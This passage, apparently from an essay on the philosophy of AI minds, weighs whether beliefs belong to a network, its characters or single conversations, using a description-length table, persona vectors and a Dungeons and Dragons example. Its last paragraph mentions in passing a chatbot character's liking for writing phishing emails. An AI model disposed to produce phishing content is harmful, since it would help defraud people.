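| None, just a list of choices | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One believer | 40 | 881 | 921 |
| Two characters | 80 | 88 | 168 |
| A new believer with its own ranking in every conversation | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

With one believer, we can predict each choice only 70% of the time, so recording it still takes 0.88 bits. With two characters, we need to record only which one took part in each conversation. Adding the second character saves far more bits than describing it takes, which isn't true of the other 98.

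The division also wouldn't help if the choices were coin tosses. A defender could still assign each conversation to whichever of two opposite rankings fit it better, and this would match about 62% of the choices. But the full description would take about 1,140 bits, which is longer than the list of choices. The exact length depends on how we write the descriptions, so a small difference would be weak evidence either way.

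A defender also has to say which character is speaking before seeing the answer that needs explaining. Persona vectors could help. The division into characters would have support that did not come from the choices themselves if activations recorded before the choice showed which character was active, and if changing those activations changed the ranking the agent followed.

The penalty also fits an example in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026), in which two friends play Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a rambling bard. Attributing beliefs only to the two players explains the game more simply than attributing them to the queen and the bard as well. Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is different, because we can't predict the conversation efficiently without attributing mental states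 to the character. They locate the character in the exchange between the user and the network, so it could survive a change of network, as Chalmers's thread does.

The best unit to attribute an attitude to may also depend on the attitude. A network that gives Paris as the capital of France will probably do so in almost every conversation, so attributing a separate belief about Paris to each conversation would make the description longer without improving its predictions. The network's estimate of whether a particular player is the werewolf depends on the reasoning in one conversation. How much it likes writing phishing emails seems to depend on the character.
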